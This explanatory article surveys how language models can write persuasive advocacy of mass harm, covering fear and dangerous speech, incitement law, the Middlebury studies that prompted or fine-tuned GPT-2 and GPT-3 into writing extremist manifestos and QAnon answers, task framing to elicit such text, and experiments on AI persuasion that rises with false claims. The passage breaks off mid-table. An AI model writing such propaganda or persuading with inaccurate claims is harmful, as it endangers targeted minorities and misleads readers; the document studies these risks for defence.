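# Persuasive hateful content written by language models on request

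## What this kind of text is and how it differs from abuse

Advocacy of mass harm is text arguing that violence against a group of people is justified, necessary or good. People have long written it in pamphlets, newspapers and manifestos. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write it in seconds on request, though some models comply far more often than others.

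Persuasive hateful content can look like ordinary coursework. A typical essay blames some problem on a group, gives reasons, answers likely objections and proposes what to do. It may contain no insults. A slur, by contrast, expresses contempt for a group, usually in a word or two, and gives a listener who does not already share that contempt no reason to adopt it.

Persuasive hateful text also differs from abuse in how it causes harm. The Dangerous Speech Project, which studies the rhetoric that comes before mass violence, separates direct from indirect harm in its practical guide. Someone who shouts a racist insult at a stranger humiliates or frightens that stranger directly. Speech causes indirect harm when it moves other people to think or act against a group, whose members may never see the words. One message can do both, but a reasoned case for violence does most of its harm through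 the people it convinces.

### Hate speech, fear speech and dangerous speech

Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group defined by a trait such as religion, ethnicity or sexuality. Ruscher (2024), in *Hate Speech*, treats derogatory group labels as its most typical form, and also includes dehumanising metaphors, hostile examples and threatening images. Scholars do not agree on a definition. Ruscher's open questions include whether the speaker must intend harm, whether the targets must know of it, and whether local law should set the limits. The Dangerous Speech Project finds the word "hate" unclear, since it could refer to what the speaker feels, what the speaker wants an audience to feel, or what the people under attack experience.

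A calm essay in favour of killing or expelling a minority is hate speech on most of these definitions, because it vilifies people for what they are. But it lacks the vocabulary by which people and software usually recognise hate speech. It also differs from cruder hate speech partly in how fully it spells out its reasoning. Ruscher points out that even crude hate speech relies on bad reasoning, for example when a speaker overestimates how often a small minority commits some rare and shocking act.

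Fear speech presents a group as a threat to the reader's own group, often in a reasoned tone and without insults. Saha, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate*, took the concept from the human rights scholar Antoine Buyse and applied it to messages about Muslims in thousands of public WhatsApp groups on Indian politics. Their writers made Muslims seem threatening by attributing past or present wrongs to them, portraying their traditions as harmful, and predicting a takeover. Most of the messages contained no abusive statements, and an automatic toxicity scorer rated them milder than hate speech. Saha and colleagues suggest that India's strict hate speech laws lead many users to avoid direct calls for violence and choose this subtler form.

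Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner (2026), in *From Emotion to Expression*, define the term more broadly. On their account fear speech is a deliberate act of communication that portrays some target as a cultural, societal or existential threat, chiefly in order to evoke fear and so to influence attitudes, justify actions or shape policy. The target can be an institution as well as a group, and hostility to a minority is not essential. They also describe two techniques that suit an essay well:

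- **Securitisation**, a term from political science, means presenting an issue as a threat to a community's survival. If the public accepts that description, measures that it would otherwise reject begin to look justified.
- **Presupposition** means treating a disputed claim as common knowledge. A writer who warns that refugees will ruin a country "again" has slipped in the claim that they ruined it before, and has offered no argument for it.

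Dangerous speech is any expression that makes its audience more likely to commit or condone violence against another group. Susan Benesch, founder of the Dangerous Speech Project, named the category after noticing that similar fear-inducing rhetoric rises before mass violence in very different countries. Condoning matters because few people take part even in large-scale violence, but many more approve of it. In *Dangerous speech*, Benesch defines the concept by a specific harm, violence between groups, rather than by content alone or the speaker's intent. She adds that the effects build gradually through repetition.

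The project's guide lists recurring patterns, called hallmarks. Dehumanisation is the best known. In another, "accusation in a mirror", the speaker accuses the other group of the same violence that the speaker hopes to see committed against it. A supposed plan of extermination makes killing seem necessary, as self-defence for a whole people, whereas dehumanisation can make it seem acceptable. The other hallmarks are claims that outsiders threaten the group's purity, claims that they attack its women and girls, and accusations of disloyalty against members who sympathise with them.

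A hallmark alone does not make a message dangerous. Analysts who follow the guide weigh the message, audience, context, speaker and medium, and they always need at least inflammatory content and a susceptible audience. A researcher who sends a request to a language model and reads the reply has only the message, because the text has no audience until somebody publishes it. Such a test can show that a model will write advocacy of mass harm, but the researcher can only guess whether the output would be dangerous speech.

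The categories overlap a good deal. A slur shouted in the street is hate speech, though it may persuade nobody. A false rumour about child kidnappers can be dangerous speech without expressing hatred. According to the guide, mobs in India had lynched 33 people since 2017 after such rumours. An essay warning that a minority is about to destroy the nation is fear speech. Most definitions would also make it hate speech, and it could be dangerous speech in front of a frightened audience. It becomes advocacy of mass harm when the writer concludes that violence is the right response.

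### Where the law draws the line

In law, incitement means urging others to commit a crime, and the tests for it differ by country and treaty. The UN's *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948, reissued 2023) makes "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" punishable. In 2007 the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for Rwanda held that this requires a direct appeal to commit genocide, more than a vague or indirect suggestion, and that a speaker can be guilty even if no genocide follows. The ruling appears in *Direct and public incitement to commit genocide*, a case-law collection from the IRMCT, the UN body that took over the tribunal's remaining work.

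According to the same ruling, the experts who prepared the first draft of the Convention also wanted to outlaw public propaganda that made genocide appear "necessary, legitimate or excusable". That wording fits a calm essay in favour of mass killing almost exactly. A later committee left the provision out.

American law protects more speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader under a state law against advocating the "duty, necessity, or propriety" of violence for political ends. The Court held that a state may forbid advocacy of force only where it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to produce it. It distinguished teaching in the abstract that violence is morally necessary from preparing a group to carry it out.

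An essay that argues in general terms for destroying a group, without naming a time or place, could therefore fall outside both rules. It might still be an offence elsewhere. Norway's penal code, for instance, covers inciting hatred or persecution of people because of their religion or ethnic origin. Private companies can also set stricter limits than the state, as YouTube does by banning content that promotes violence or hatred against listed groups. Criminal law is a poor guide for a developer deciding which requests a language model should decline, because much advocacy of mass harm is lawful to publish somewhere.

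### How a model learns to write, and to decline

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They gather an enormous body of writing, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have the model estimate which token comes next at each point. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over a very large number of these adjustments, the model learns grammar, facts and the conventions of different kinds of writing. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, an article from the British security research centre CREST, describes the practical appeal of a single model that, once trained on very broad data, can serve many purposes with little further training.

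Training a model to predict text does not by itself train it to avoid extremist writing. If the text so far is the opening of a manifesto, the most likely continuation is more of the manifesto.

Developers deal with this mainly in post-training, the stage in which the model learns to follow instructions and to decline some of them. They give it examples of good replies, collect ratings of its own replies, and adjust its parameters to make highly rated replies more likely. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal, and declining a legitimate request, such as a historian's request for an analysis of Nazi propaganda, is called over-refusal.

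A system prompt or fine-tuning can alter this behaviour later. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or operator gives the model before the user writes anything. A school might use one to make the model act as a history tutor. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its developer has made the parameters available for download.

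A user can ask for text advocating mass harm without saying they want to hurt anyone. They can present the request as a piece of work, such as an essay, a debate speech or study material. This is called task framing. Researchers who test how models respond often count persuasion attempts, which are outputs that appear aimed at shaping someone's beliefs or intended actions, whether or not they succeed. The attempt rate is the share of requests on which a model makes such an attempt.

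### The Middlebury studies of 2019 and 2020

Concern about extremist uses of language models is older than chat assistants. In 2019 the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested OpenAI's GPT-2 by fine-tuning it on extremist texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. The team rented a modest virtual machine to match what a group without state backing could use, and training on the manifestos of white supremacist mass shooters took 10 to 12 hours. The model then wrote convincing manifestos, but everything it produced sounded like a manifesto, and a version trained on one ideology could not easily switch to another.

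A year later, two members of the centre, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), tested the next model in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*. They did not need to fine-tune GPT-3, because it could pick up a pattern from a few samples in the request, so they gave it short extracts and let it continue. When asked plain questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory, the model gave neutral and largely accurate answers. After three slanted sample answers, it answered those questions as a believer would. It also extended discussions in the style of a defunct neo-Nazi forum, writing in several voices, and wrote manifestos in the style of several movements.

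McGuffie and Newhouse worried about the fall in the cost and skill needed to produce this kind of text. They judged OpenAI's precautions to be strong, but feared that others would copy the technology without any safeguards. They also thought synthetic text might be less effective among extremists because extremists deeply distrust outsiders.

Both studies are dated. GPT-3 in 2020 had not gone through the post-training that teaches current assistants to follow instructions and refuse, and OpenAI relied on controlling who could use the model and on filters around it. The 2020 results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a 2026 model would comply. They do show that the ability to write such text came with large-scale training on prediction, before anyone had taught a model to be helpful. McGuffie and Newhouse took their published samples from the first or second try, which helps guard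 against picking only the best, but they reported no success rate and did not test the texts on readers. As specialists, they judged the output compelling themselves, and they recommended a survey to find out whether other people would believe it.

### Three things "fluent" can mean

Calling such output fluent conflates three properties that can vary independently. Fluency in the strict sense is ease of reading, meaning that the sentences are grammatical and the text is coherent. The second property is tone, which can be civil, even learned, or coarse. The third is information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a message or conversation, whether true or false.

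The GPT-3 samples show that the first two can occur separately. The imitation forum posts read easily and were as foul as the originals. When McGuffie and Newhouse had the model write antisemitic comments in Russian, it made more grammatical mistakes than in English, but the comments were still understandable and kept to the ideology. Information density is independent of both, since a well-written sermon on national decline can contain no checkable claims and a badly written list of invented crime figures can contain dozens.

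Tone matters most for moderation, because a classifier (a program that assigns text to a category, such as hateful or not hateful) trained to detect insults can miss a polite essay. Saha and colleagues found this weakness when they ran an existing hate speech detector on fear speech. Ease of reading can affect whether people think a human wrote the text, and information density can affect how much a reader would have to check before rejecting the argument. If an experiment found that messages with more claims changed more minds, it would not show whether good grammar or politeness also contributed.

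## Why an argued case for violence can do more harm than an insult

An argued case for violence could do more harm than an insult because readers may be slower to recognise it as prejudice. They may also find it easier to believe, share it more widely, and come away with a justification they can repeat to others. Researchers have studied each possibility, but usually separately and with material that people wrote. Few measured whether anyone became more willing to accept violence.

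### Subtle and blatant prejudice

Social psychologists distinguish blatant from subtle prejudice, and Pettigrew and Meertens published a widely used measure of both in 1995. The blatant statements express open rejection of a group or of close contact with it, such as objecting to a qualified Muslim as one's boss. The subtle statements defend traditional values, exaggerate cultural differences or deny any warm feeling towards the group. One example is the claim that Muslims teach their children the wrong values for success in the country where they live. According to the theory behind the measure, Western European societies disapprove of open prejudice, so people express their prejudice in forms that do not look like it. Readers have less reason to discount what a speaker says if they do not recognise the speaker as prejudiced.

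Stanke, Kuper and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminatory, yet socially accepted?*, tested whether the distinction between subtle and blatant statements holds for the people they target. They asked 375 people living in Germany who could be targets of ethnic or religious prejudice to each rate all 20 statements, reworded to refer to their own group. Participants rated the subtle statements as more socially accepted and less discriminatory than the blatant ones, and reported less anger, fear, sadness and disgust at them. Most of the gap in the discrimination ratings came from the statements that exaggerate cultural differences. These are the closest in the set to an argued essay, because they make a claim about what a group is like.

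The contrast was weaker than the theory suggests. Participants rated both kinds of statement above the midpoint of the scale for social acceptance, so they did not think that German society reliably rejects even blatant prejudice. They also rated both kinds above the midpoint for discrimination. Among participants who encountered such remarks at least a few times a month, there was no significant difference in how acceptable they rated the two kinds.

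Targets of prejudice are also not the readers a propagandist hopes to win over. Stanke and colleagues cite older studies of other people, mostly students, who likewise rated subtle statements as more acceptable than blatant ones. But none of this work measured persuasion, and even the blatant statements were civil sentences without slurs. A model-written essay in favour of killing a minority would have a subtle tone but a conclusion about as blatant as possible, and it is unclear which a reader would react to first.

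### Ease of reading and belief

People tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easier to take in, a quality psychologists call processing fluency. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed participants simple statements placing a city in a country, printed in colours that stood out well or poorly from the background. Participants judged the easily visible statements true more often than chance, and the others at about chance. People also rate a statement as truer if they have met it before. This is one reason to take seriously Benesch's point that dangerous speech works gradually.

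These experiments support a narrower claim than writers sometimes draw from them. Participants mostly judged trivia that they could not check from memory, and they had no moral stake in the answers. People also learn how to interpret ease of processing. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on material in which the easily processed statements were usually false, and the participants began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood.

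An essay arguing for violence usually rests on factual premises, such as a claim that some group commits most of the crime in a city. Good prose might make such a premise more believable to readers who don't know the figures, but it is much less likely to convince them that the group should die. Text that is easier to process also tends to be more believable (the processing fluency effect), but this gives an essay no advantage over an insult, because few things are easier to process than a slur. If the effect matters here, it favors well-written essays over badly written ones.

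### Giving readers a justification

Most people object strongly to violence against their neighbours, and an argued text can respond to their objections. Benesch's hallmarks can be read as such responses. Dehumanisation responds to the objection that the victims are human beings, and accusation in a mirror to the objection that they have done nothing. The claims about women and purity make waiting seem irresponsible, and accusations of disloyalty discourage group members from speaking up.

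An insult can dehumanise a targeted group in a single word. The other hallmarks take more room, because the speaker has to say what the group has done or is planning to do. An essay can combine all the hallmarks and present violence as the conclusion. This argument is based on the structure of the texts, and no experiment has shown that adding a hallmark to a text makes its readers more accepting of violence.

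A model from the social psychologist Stephen Reicher and his colleagues describes a similar progression. Gerard, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *Fear and Loathing on the Frontline*, summarise its five steps:

1. People form a cohesive group.
2. They place some other population outside it.
3. They come to see the outsiders as a threat to the group's existence.
4. They portray their own group as virtuous.
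5. They celebrate the destruction of the outsiders as a defence of that virtue.

By the last step, supporters see killing as a moral duty and can still think of themselves as decent. Insults help with the second step but offer little for the fourth and fifth. Gerard and colleagues looked for language that casts outsiders as fundamentally different and dangerous in millions of Telegram posts by Russian and Ukrainian war bloggers, and in a smaller set of posts from Gab, a lightly moderated social network popular with American conservatives. Such language often appeared together with moral language, and it attracted a good deal of attention, especially during crises. These results fit the model, but they don't show that readers moved from one step to the next.

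Fear may also change what people support. In *On the rise of fear speech in online social media*, Saha, Garimella and colleagues cite two experiments in which psychologists first made participants think about their own death. In one, Iranian students who had preferred a message about the value of human life moved towards a supporter of suicide bombing. In the other, support for a fictional charismatic leader who stressed the greatness of the group rose about eightfold. These results deserve some caution because Many Labs 4, a multi-laboratory project, later failed to reproduce another well-known effect of thinking about death.

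### Fear speech on WhatsApp and Gab

The largest body of data on argued hostility comes from two studies of fear speech by overlapping teams: the study of Indian WhatsApp groups and a 2023 study of Gab. In both, the researchers scored posts with Perspective, an automatic tool that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1.

| | WhatsApp | Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Period | August 2018 to August 2019 | October 2016 to July 2018 |
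| Fear speech posts | 7,845, from 1,142 unique messages that people labelled | about 400,000, which a classifier labelled |
| Main comparison | 19,107 other posts mentioning Muslims | about 700,000 hate speech posts |
| Average toxicity of fear speech | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Average toxicity of hate speech | 0.57 (155 posts from another dataset) | 0.69 |

The gap between fear speech and hate speech was wider on Gab than on WhatsApp. The useful finding in the Gab study by Saha and colleagues is that the tool could hardly tell fear speech, which scored 0.51 for toxicity, from ordinary posts, which scored 0.47. Ordinary Gab posts are themselves fairly rough, so the abstract overstates the result when it describes fear speech as having "almost zero toxic content".

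In Saha and colleagues' WhatsApp data, the average fear speech message was shared by more users, sent to more groups and circulated for longer than the average other message about Muslims. About 10 per cent of the users who posted fear speech posted roughly 90 per cent of it. These users were slightly more central in the network than comparable users, and 8 per cent of them were administrators of the groups where they posted it. The study compared fear speech with other messages about Muslims, not specifically with insults, so its figures are not evidence that a reasoned warning travels further than an insult.

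In their Gab study, Saha and colleagues compared 479 of the heaviest posters of fear speech with 483 of the heaviest posters of hate speech, leaving out anyone who was among the heaviest posters of both. The fear speech users had more followers, were more central in the network, and reached its innermost part slightly sooner, after 2.8 months on average against 3.3. Users who never posted either kind of speech made up 21 per cent of the fear speech users' followers and 18 per cent of the hate speech users' followers. The average fear speech post received about five reposts, and the average hate speech post about three.

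The team then looked at 179 active users who posted neither kind of speech themselves but followed at least one heavy poster of each. Fear speech made up about 1.5 per cent of the posts they received and hate speech about 2 per cent. Even so, they reposted fear speech about four times as often, though the absolute numbers were small, at 1.10 reposts per person against 0.28.

This evidence is all observational. Well-connected people may write more fear speech, in which case their position in the network would explain its reach better than its content does. The labels are also rough: human annotators agreed only modestly on how to label posts (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the team put the accuracy of the classifier's confident labels at a little over 70 per cent. People who chose Gab, which advertised its loose rules, are hardly representative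 of the general public.

Saha and colleagues also ran the classifier on other platforms. It labelled about 400,000 of 4.1 million tweets as fear speech and 31,000 as hate speech. The team's methods may have widened this gap, because they collected the tweets by searching for keywords from fear speech topics and set a stricter threshold for the hate speech label. They also suggest that Twitter was already removing much of the crude material. If so, fear speech may have reached more people partly because moderators left it up.

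Sharing a message is different from believing it, and there is one direct test of belief. Saha and colleagues paired 100 fear speech posts with 100 hate speech posts and asked 246 online workers which post in a pair they believed more. Nine workers judged each pair, and the majority chose the fear speech post in 69 of the 100 pairs.

The result points in the expected direction, but it's hard to tell how strong the evidence is. Many insults make no claim that anyone could believe or disbelieve, so a post with any factual claim has an advantage when judges are asked which is more believable. The judges also had to choose one post from each pair even if they believed neither, so a judge who found a warning about migrants slightly less absurd than a string of abuse would have been counted as finding it more believable.

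In the WhatsApp study, Saha and colleagues also surveyed group members on the same question, using Facebook advertisements to reach them, and received 119 responses. People from groups where fear speech circulated seemed more inclined to believe and share its claims than people from other groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. They may also have joined those groups because they already held such views. Shankaran and colleagues reviewed the available datasets on fear and found that most came from computer science and few from the social sciences. That may help explain why researchers know much more about how fear speech spreads than about how it affects readers.

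### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994 the Hutu-led government of Rwanda organised the killing of at least half a million members of the Tutsi minority. Militias did much of the killing, and many civilians took part. The radio station RTLM had been broadcasting since July 1993 and had quickly become the country's most popular. Its broadcasters called for the extermination of the Tutsi and described this as self-defence. They reported atrocities by Tutsi rebels, alleged a wider conspiracy, and compared Tutsis to insects.

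Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much of the violence the station caused. A hill between a transmitter and a village blocks the signal, and within a small area, which villages lie behind a hill is close to random. He could not rely on a simple comparison of places with and without reception, because the station's founders had probably chosen transmitter sites that would reach a sympathetic audience.

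He used engineering software to predict the signal for every 90-metre square of the country, and from this he worked out what share of each village had reception. He then compared villages within the same commune, a local district, while adjusting for their distance from the transmitter and their altitude. As a measure of violence he took the number of people whom community courts later prosecuted for crimes during the genocide. The sample covered 1,065 of Rwanda's 1,513 villages. In simplified form the equation was:

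log(prosecutions) = β × share of village with reception + village characteristics + commune effect + error

The estimate of β for all violence was between 0.484 and 0.526, depending on the characteristics included. Because the outcome is a logarithm, going from no reception to full reception multiplies prosecutions by e^β, an increase of 62 to 69 per cent. Most villages differed in reception by less than that. A rise in coverage of one standard deviation, a typical difference between villages, was associated with 12 to 13 per cent more prosecutions.

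To check the result, Yanagizawa-Drott also tested reception of Radio Rwanda, a much less extreme state station. It had no significant effect, so access to a radio signal alone does not seem to explain the violence. He then used a second measure, the deaths of respondents' children in a household survey from 1999 and 2000, and found that these were also more common where RTLM reception was better.

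He also found that militia violence rose in villages whose neighbours within ten kilometres could hear the station. He attributed about 16,000 militia participants to this spillover and about 6,000 to direct reception. Interviews by other researchers suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited people face to face in nearby villages. In all, he attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, roughly 10 per cent of the total.

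The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier challenged the idea that the radio drove the genocide, in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). In a condensed version, *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he complains that few of the people making strong claims about RTLM had tested them. His own tests raised several problems:

- **Exposure.** The killing was national, while the available evidence suggested that RTLM's range was not. United Nations figures put radio ownership below 10 per cent, although people could listen together.
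- **Timing.** Straus drew up four possible maps of the station's range and compared them with the dates on which killing began in about two-thirds of Rwanda's communes. None of the maps clearly fitted the idea that broadcasts set off the violence.
- **Named targets.** The judges who convicted RTLM's founders listed about ten cases in which broadcasters named people or places that killers then attacked. Straus points out that even 200 such cases would be a small share of the violence.

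He still concluded that the station had a "marginal but real" impact. It helped set off some attacks, especially around the capital, and helped strengthen local hardliners.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. If RTLM was responsible for a tenth of the perpetrators, nine-tenths would have taken part without it, which fits Straus's view that other forces drove the genocide. *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a Good Authority post about an early draft of the radio estimate, adds that a local average effect cannot disprove Straus's main argument that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence.

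Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree about exposure to RTLM's broadcasts. Straus relied on trial testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital. Yanagizawa-Drott, using information from the government's broadcasting agency, puts it at 1,000 watts. If he is right, Straus's maps understate the station's reach. However, Yanagizawa-Drott had no data on who within range tuned in, and the 1991 census put average radio ownership in his sample at 34 per cent. A later journal article, which the American free-speech group FIRE has publicised, questions on similar grounds whether RTLM contributed meaningfully to the violence.

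Even if the estimate of 10 per cent is right, it doesn't isolate the effect of argument, because RTLM's broadcasters mixed reasons with abuse. They also made it clear that the new government would not punish people for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that it would treat Hutus who refused to join in as accomplices of the enemy. A listener could have decided that taking part was safe, profitable or compulsory without accepting any argument that it was right.

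RTLM also had almost all the features beyond the message itself that analysts look for when they use Benesch's framework. The government backed the speakers, and listeners trusted them more than they trusted the state station. Radio was most people's only source of news. The audience was living through a civil war, and the president had just been assassinated. An anonymous essay from a language model might repeat the station's reasoning, but it would have no comparable authority unless an influential person or organisation chose to publish it. Evidence from Rwanda is therefore more useful for understanding the effects of propaganda used by a violent government than the effects of a single text without such support.

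### What the audience already believes

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares places with better and worse radio reception before and after the Nazis gained control of broadcasting. While the democratic government controlled political news, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with access to radio. The effect reversed once Hitler became chancellor and the broadcasts began to favour the party. Under the dictatorship, radio helped the party recruit members and led ordinary people to commit more antisemitic acts and denounce more Jews to the authorities.

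Antisemitic propaganda broadcasts were most effective where antisemitism had historically been strong. Where it had historically been weak, exposure to the broadcasts reduced hostile acts.

Written advocacy of mass harm may push some readers towards violence and others away from it, in which case an experiment on a general audience could find an average effect near zero. The readers who matter most would be those who already dislike the group and are looking for permission to harm it. People who seek out such material are likely to fit that description, so the public's average response may understate the risk. Even a very persuasive essay would not make every reader support killing.

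Hateful comments may divide readers in a similar way. *Hate Speech as an Indicator for the State of the Society* reports an experiment in which 920 Facebook users from Germany, Switzerland and Austria read a mock news post about Muslims or gay people, followed by eight comments, of which none, two or six were hateful. The number of hateful comments did not affect participants' estimates of how many people disliked the group. Its effect on their support for discriminatory demands depended on what they already thought of the group, which the researchers interpret as a sign that hate speech can polarise a society.

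In a more recent study of India, *Online speech and communal conflict*, Schutte, Karell and Barrett (2025) matched 22.4 million posts on the social network Koo with records of attacks on religious minorities from 2020 to 2022. Attacks on Muslims and Christians were more common when Hindu-chauvinist hashtags were more frequent. Hashtags contain no argument, so slogans and signals of allegiance may also contribute to communal violence. But rising tension may have produced both the hashtags and the attacks.

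### The harm that crude hate does

Insults can make people more prejudiced without giving them any reasons. *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice*, a summary from the International Society for Research on Aggression, describes three studies by Soral and colleagues on repeated exposure to hate speech. In a survey of 1,007 adults, those who often encountered hate speech were less sensitive to offensive language and more prejudiced against the groups it targeted. A laboratory experiment with students showed that exposure itself could cause this. Students who saw more offensive language became less sensitive to hate speech, and were then less willing to accept members of minorities in their close surroundings. The pattern was particularly strong in a survey of 682 adolescents.

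Slurs do harm through desensitisation. People react less strongly to them the more often they see them, and researchers have found the same effect with violent media. A reader who has stopped noticing slurs has lost some of the discomfort that discourages hostile behaviour, but has not accepted any claim about the group.

This makes it hard to rank the two kinds of speech. Crude hate is common and works through repetition, while an essay arguing for violence may need only one attentive reader. The two kinds could also reinforce each other, because someone desensitised by years of abuse may be less shocked by a calm proposal for violence. This is plausible, but the three studies did not test it.

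Hate speech also injures the people it is about. Participants in the study by Stanke and colleagues reported more fear, anger, sadness and disgust at blatant statements than at subtle ones, which suggests that an insult causes more immediate distress. The longer-term effects are less clear. Stanke and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of discrimination at work in which subtle and blatant treatment had similarly strong links with depression, anxiety and job stress. They also cite an experiment in which women did worse on a memory test after reading patronising sexist statements than after reading openly hostile ones. One explanation is that wondering whether an ambiguous remark was prejudiced distracts the person it targets.

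Members of a minority would have good reason to feel threatened by a polite essay proposing that they be expelled or killed, and perhaps more so if they saw other people discussing it as a serious proposal. The harm that insults do to their targets is a reason to take insults seriously, but an argued case for violence can harm those people too.

### Comparisons that researchers have not made

Very few experiments compare argued and crude hate directly. The ratings of subtle and blatant statements covered acceptability and emotional reactions, and the comparison of paired Gab posts tested which text people believed more. The experiments on desensitisation and on Facebook comments varied how much crude hate people saw, but did not have participants read a reasoned case against the same group. No published experiment appears to have measured support for violence before and after people read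 either an argued or an insulting text about the same group, and compared the changes.

Such an experiment would need at least four versions of a message. One would give reasons politely, another would give the same reasons with insults, a third would express hostility politely without reasons, and the last would contain only insults. If researchers compared only a polite essay with a string of slurs, they couldn't tell whether the reasons or the tone had made the difference. They would also need to record what participants thought of the group beforehand and contact them again weeks later.

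Nobody has done this with advocacy of mass harm, for good ethical reasons. A researcher who expects a text to make people more accepting of violence should hesitate to show it to hundreds of them. Even for their small survey, Saha and colleagues reduced the fear speech to short paraphrased claims and gave every participant links to fact checks at the end. Experiments with AI persuaders avoid most of this problem by using ordinary political questions, where changing someone's mind does no obvious harm.

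## How persuasive machine-written argument is

In experiments on ordinary political questions, conversations with the strongest language models shift people's views by roughly 9 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, more than conversations with expert human debaters do. A single short text shifts views by 6 or 7 points. The best predictor researchers have found of a model's persuasiveness is the number of factual claims it makes, and a sizeable minority of those claims are false. These results are only indirect evidence about how persuasive models are when they advocate mass harm.

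### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of these experiments ask participants how far they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100. Researchers then assign people at random either to a persuasive conversation or text, or to a control group that gets no argument on the subject. Afterwards everyone answers again. The persuasive effect is the gap between the final averages:

effect = average final score with persuasion − average final score in the control group

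Suppose 1,000 people talk with a model that argues for more nuclear power stations, while another 1,000 chat with it about their holidays. Both groups start with an average support score of 50. The first group ends at 62 and the control group at 52. The effect is 10 points rather than 12, because the control group rose by 2 without hearing the argument. Researchers usually also adjust for each person's starting score to make the estimate more precise.

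An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone's views shifted by 10 points, or that one person in five shifted by 50 and the rest did not change. When the text advocates mass harm, a few complete conversions would be more alarming than a small shift in everyone.

### Conversations about politics

The largest body of evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK, counting repeat participants each time they took part. Each participant in the treatment group talked with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

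The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points, Grok-3 by 9.1, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o by 11.8. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

The team then looked at what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.50 |
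| A second model that picks the most promising reply (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations (open-weight models) | 0.26, not significant |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence, against a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Information about the individual participant | 0.43 |

Post-training and prompting increased persuasiveness more than model size or personalisation did, by up to 51 per cent and 27 per cent respectively in relative terms. In one method, the researchers trained a second model on past conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The main model drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the best prediction. This helped the major developers' own models much less, by 0.63 points on average, but it made Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough for a laptop, about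 as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that wanted a persuasive model would therefore not need access to the largest ones, or have to accept their developers' safeguards.

The team also compared eight rhetorical strategies and found that asking the model for facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques with a good reputation among political scientists did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing, which fits the argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own views first.

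Facts seem to persuade by their number. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when the prompt asked for information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that, across strategies, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasion (95 per cent interval 0.23 to 0.38). On that estimate, going from 10 claims to 25 would add 4.5 points. Information density accounted for 44 per cent of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75 per cent among models that their developers had post-trained.

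These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that adding claims makes a reply more persuasive. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change a reply's length, tone and organisation. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was also imprecise, at 0.77 with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, because the researchers compared only eight strategies.

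### The cost in accuracy

An automatic fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, scored 81 per cent of the models' claims as more accurate than not. But accuracy fell in the conditions that made models most persuasive. When the models were prompted for information, the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

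The evidence suggests that false claims do not make a model's arguments more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims also had no added effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that has to supply 25 claims may produce false ones because it has run out of good ones.

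The team also estimated how persuasive a propagandist could be by combining the best model, prompt and training. The average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. Those conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30 per cent of which were inaccurate. A case for violence against a minority is probably more prone to inaccuracy than a case about tax policy, since fewer true facts support it.

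### Models against expert humans

None of this shows whether a model persuades better than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they randomly matched participants with a human or one of several models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, without telling them which. Pooled over the main experiments, the models' effect was 13.9 points compared with people who chatted with ChatGPT about something unpolitical.

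| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | The models' lead in points |
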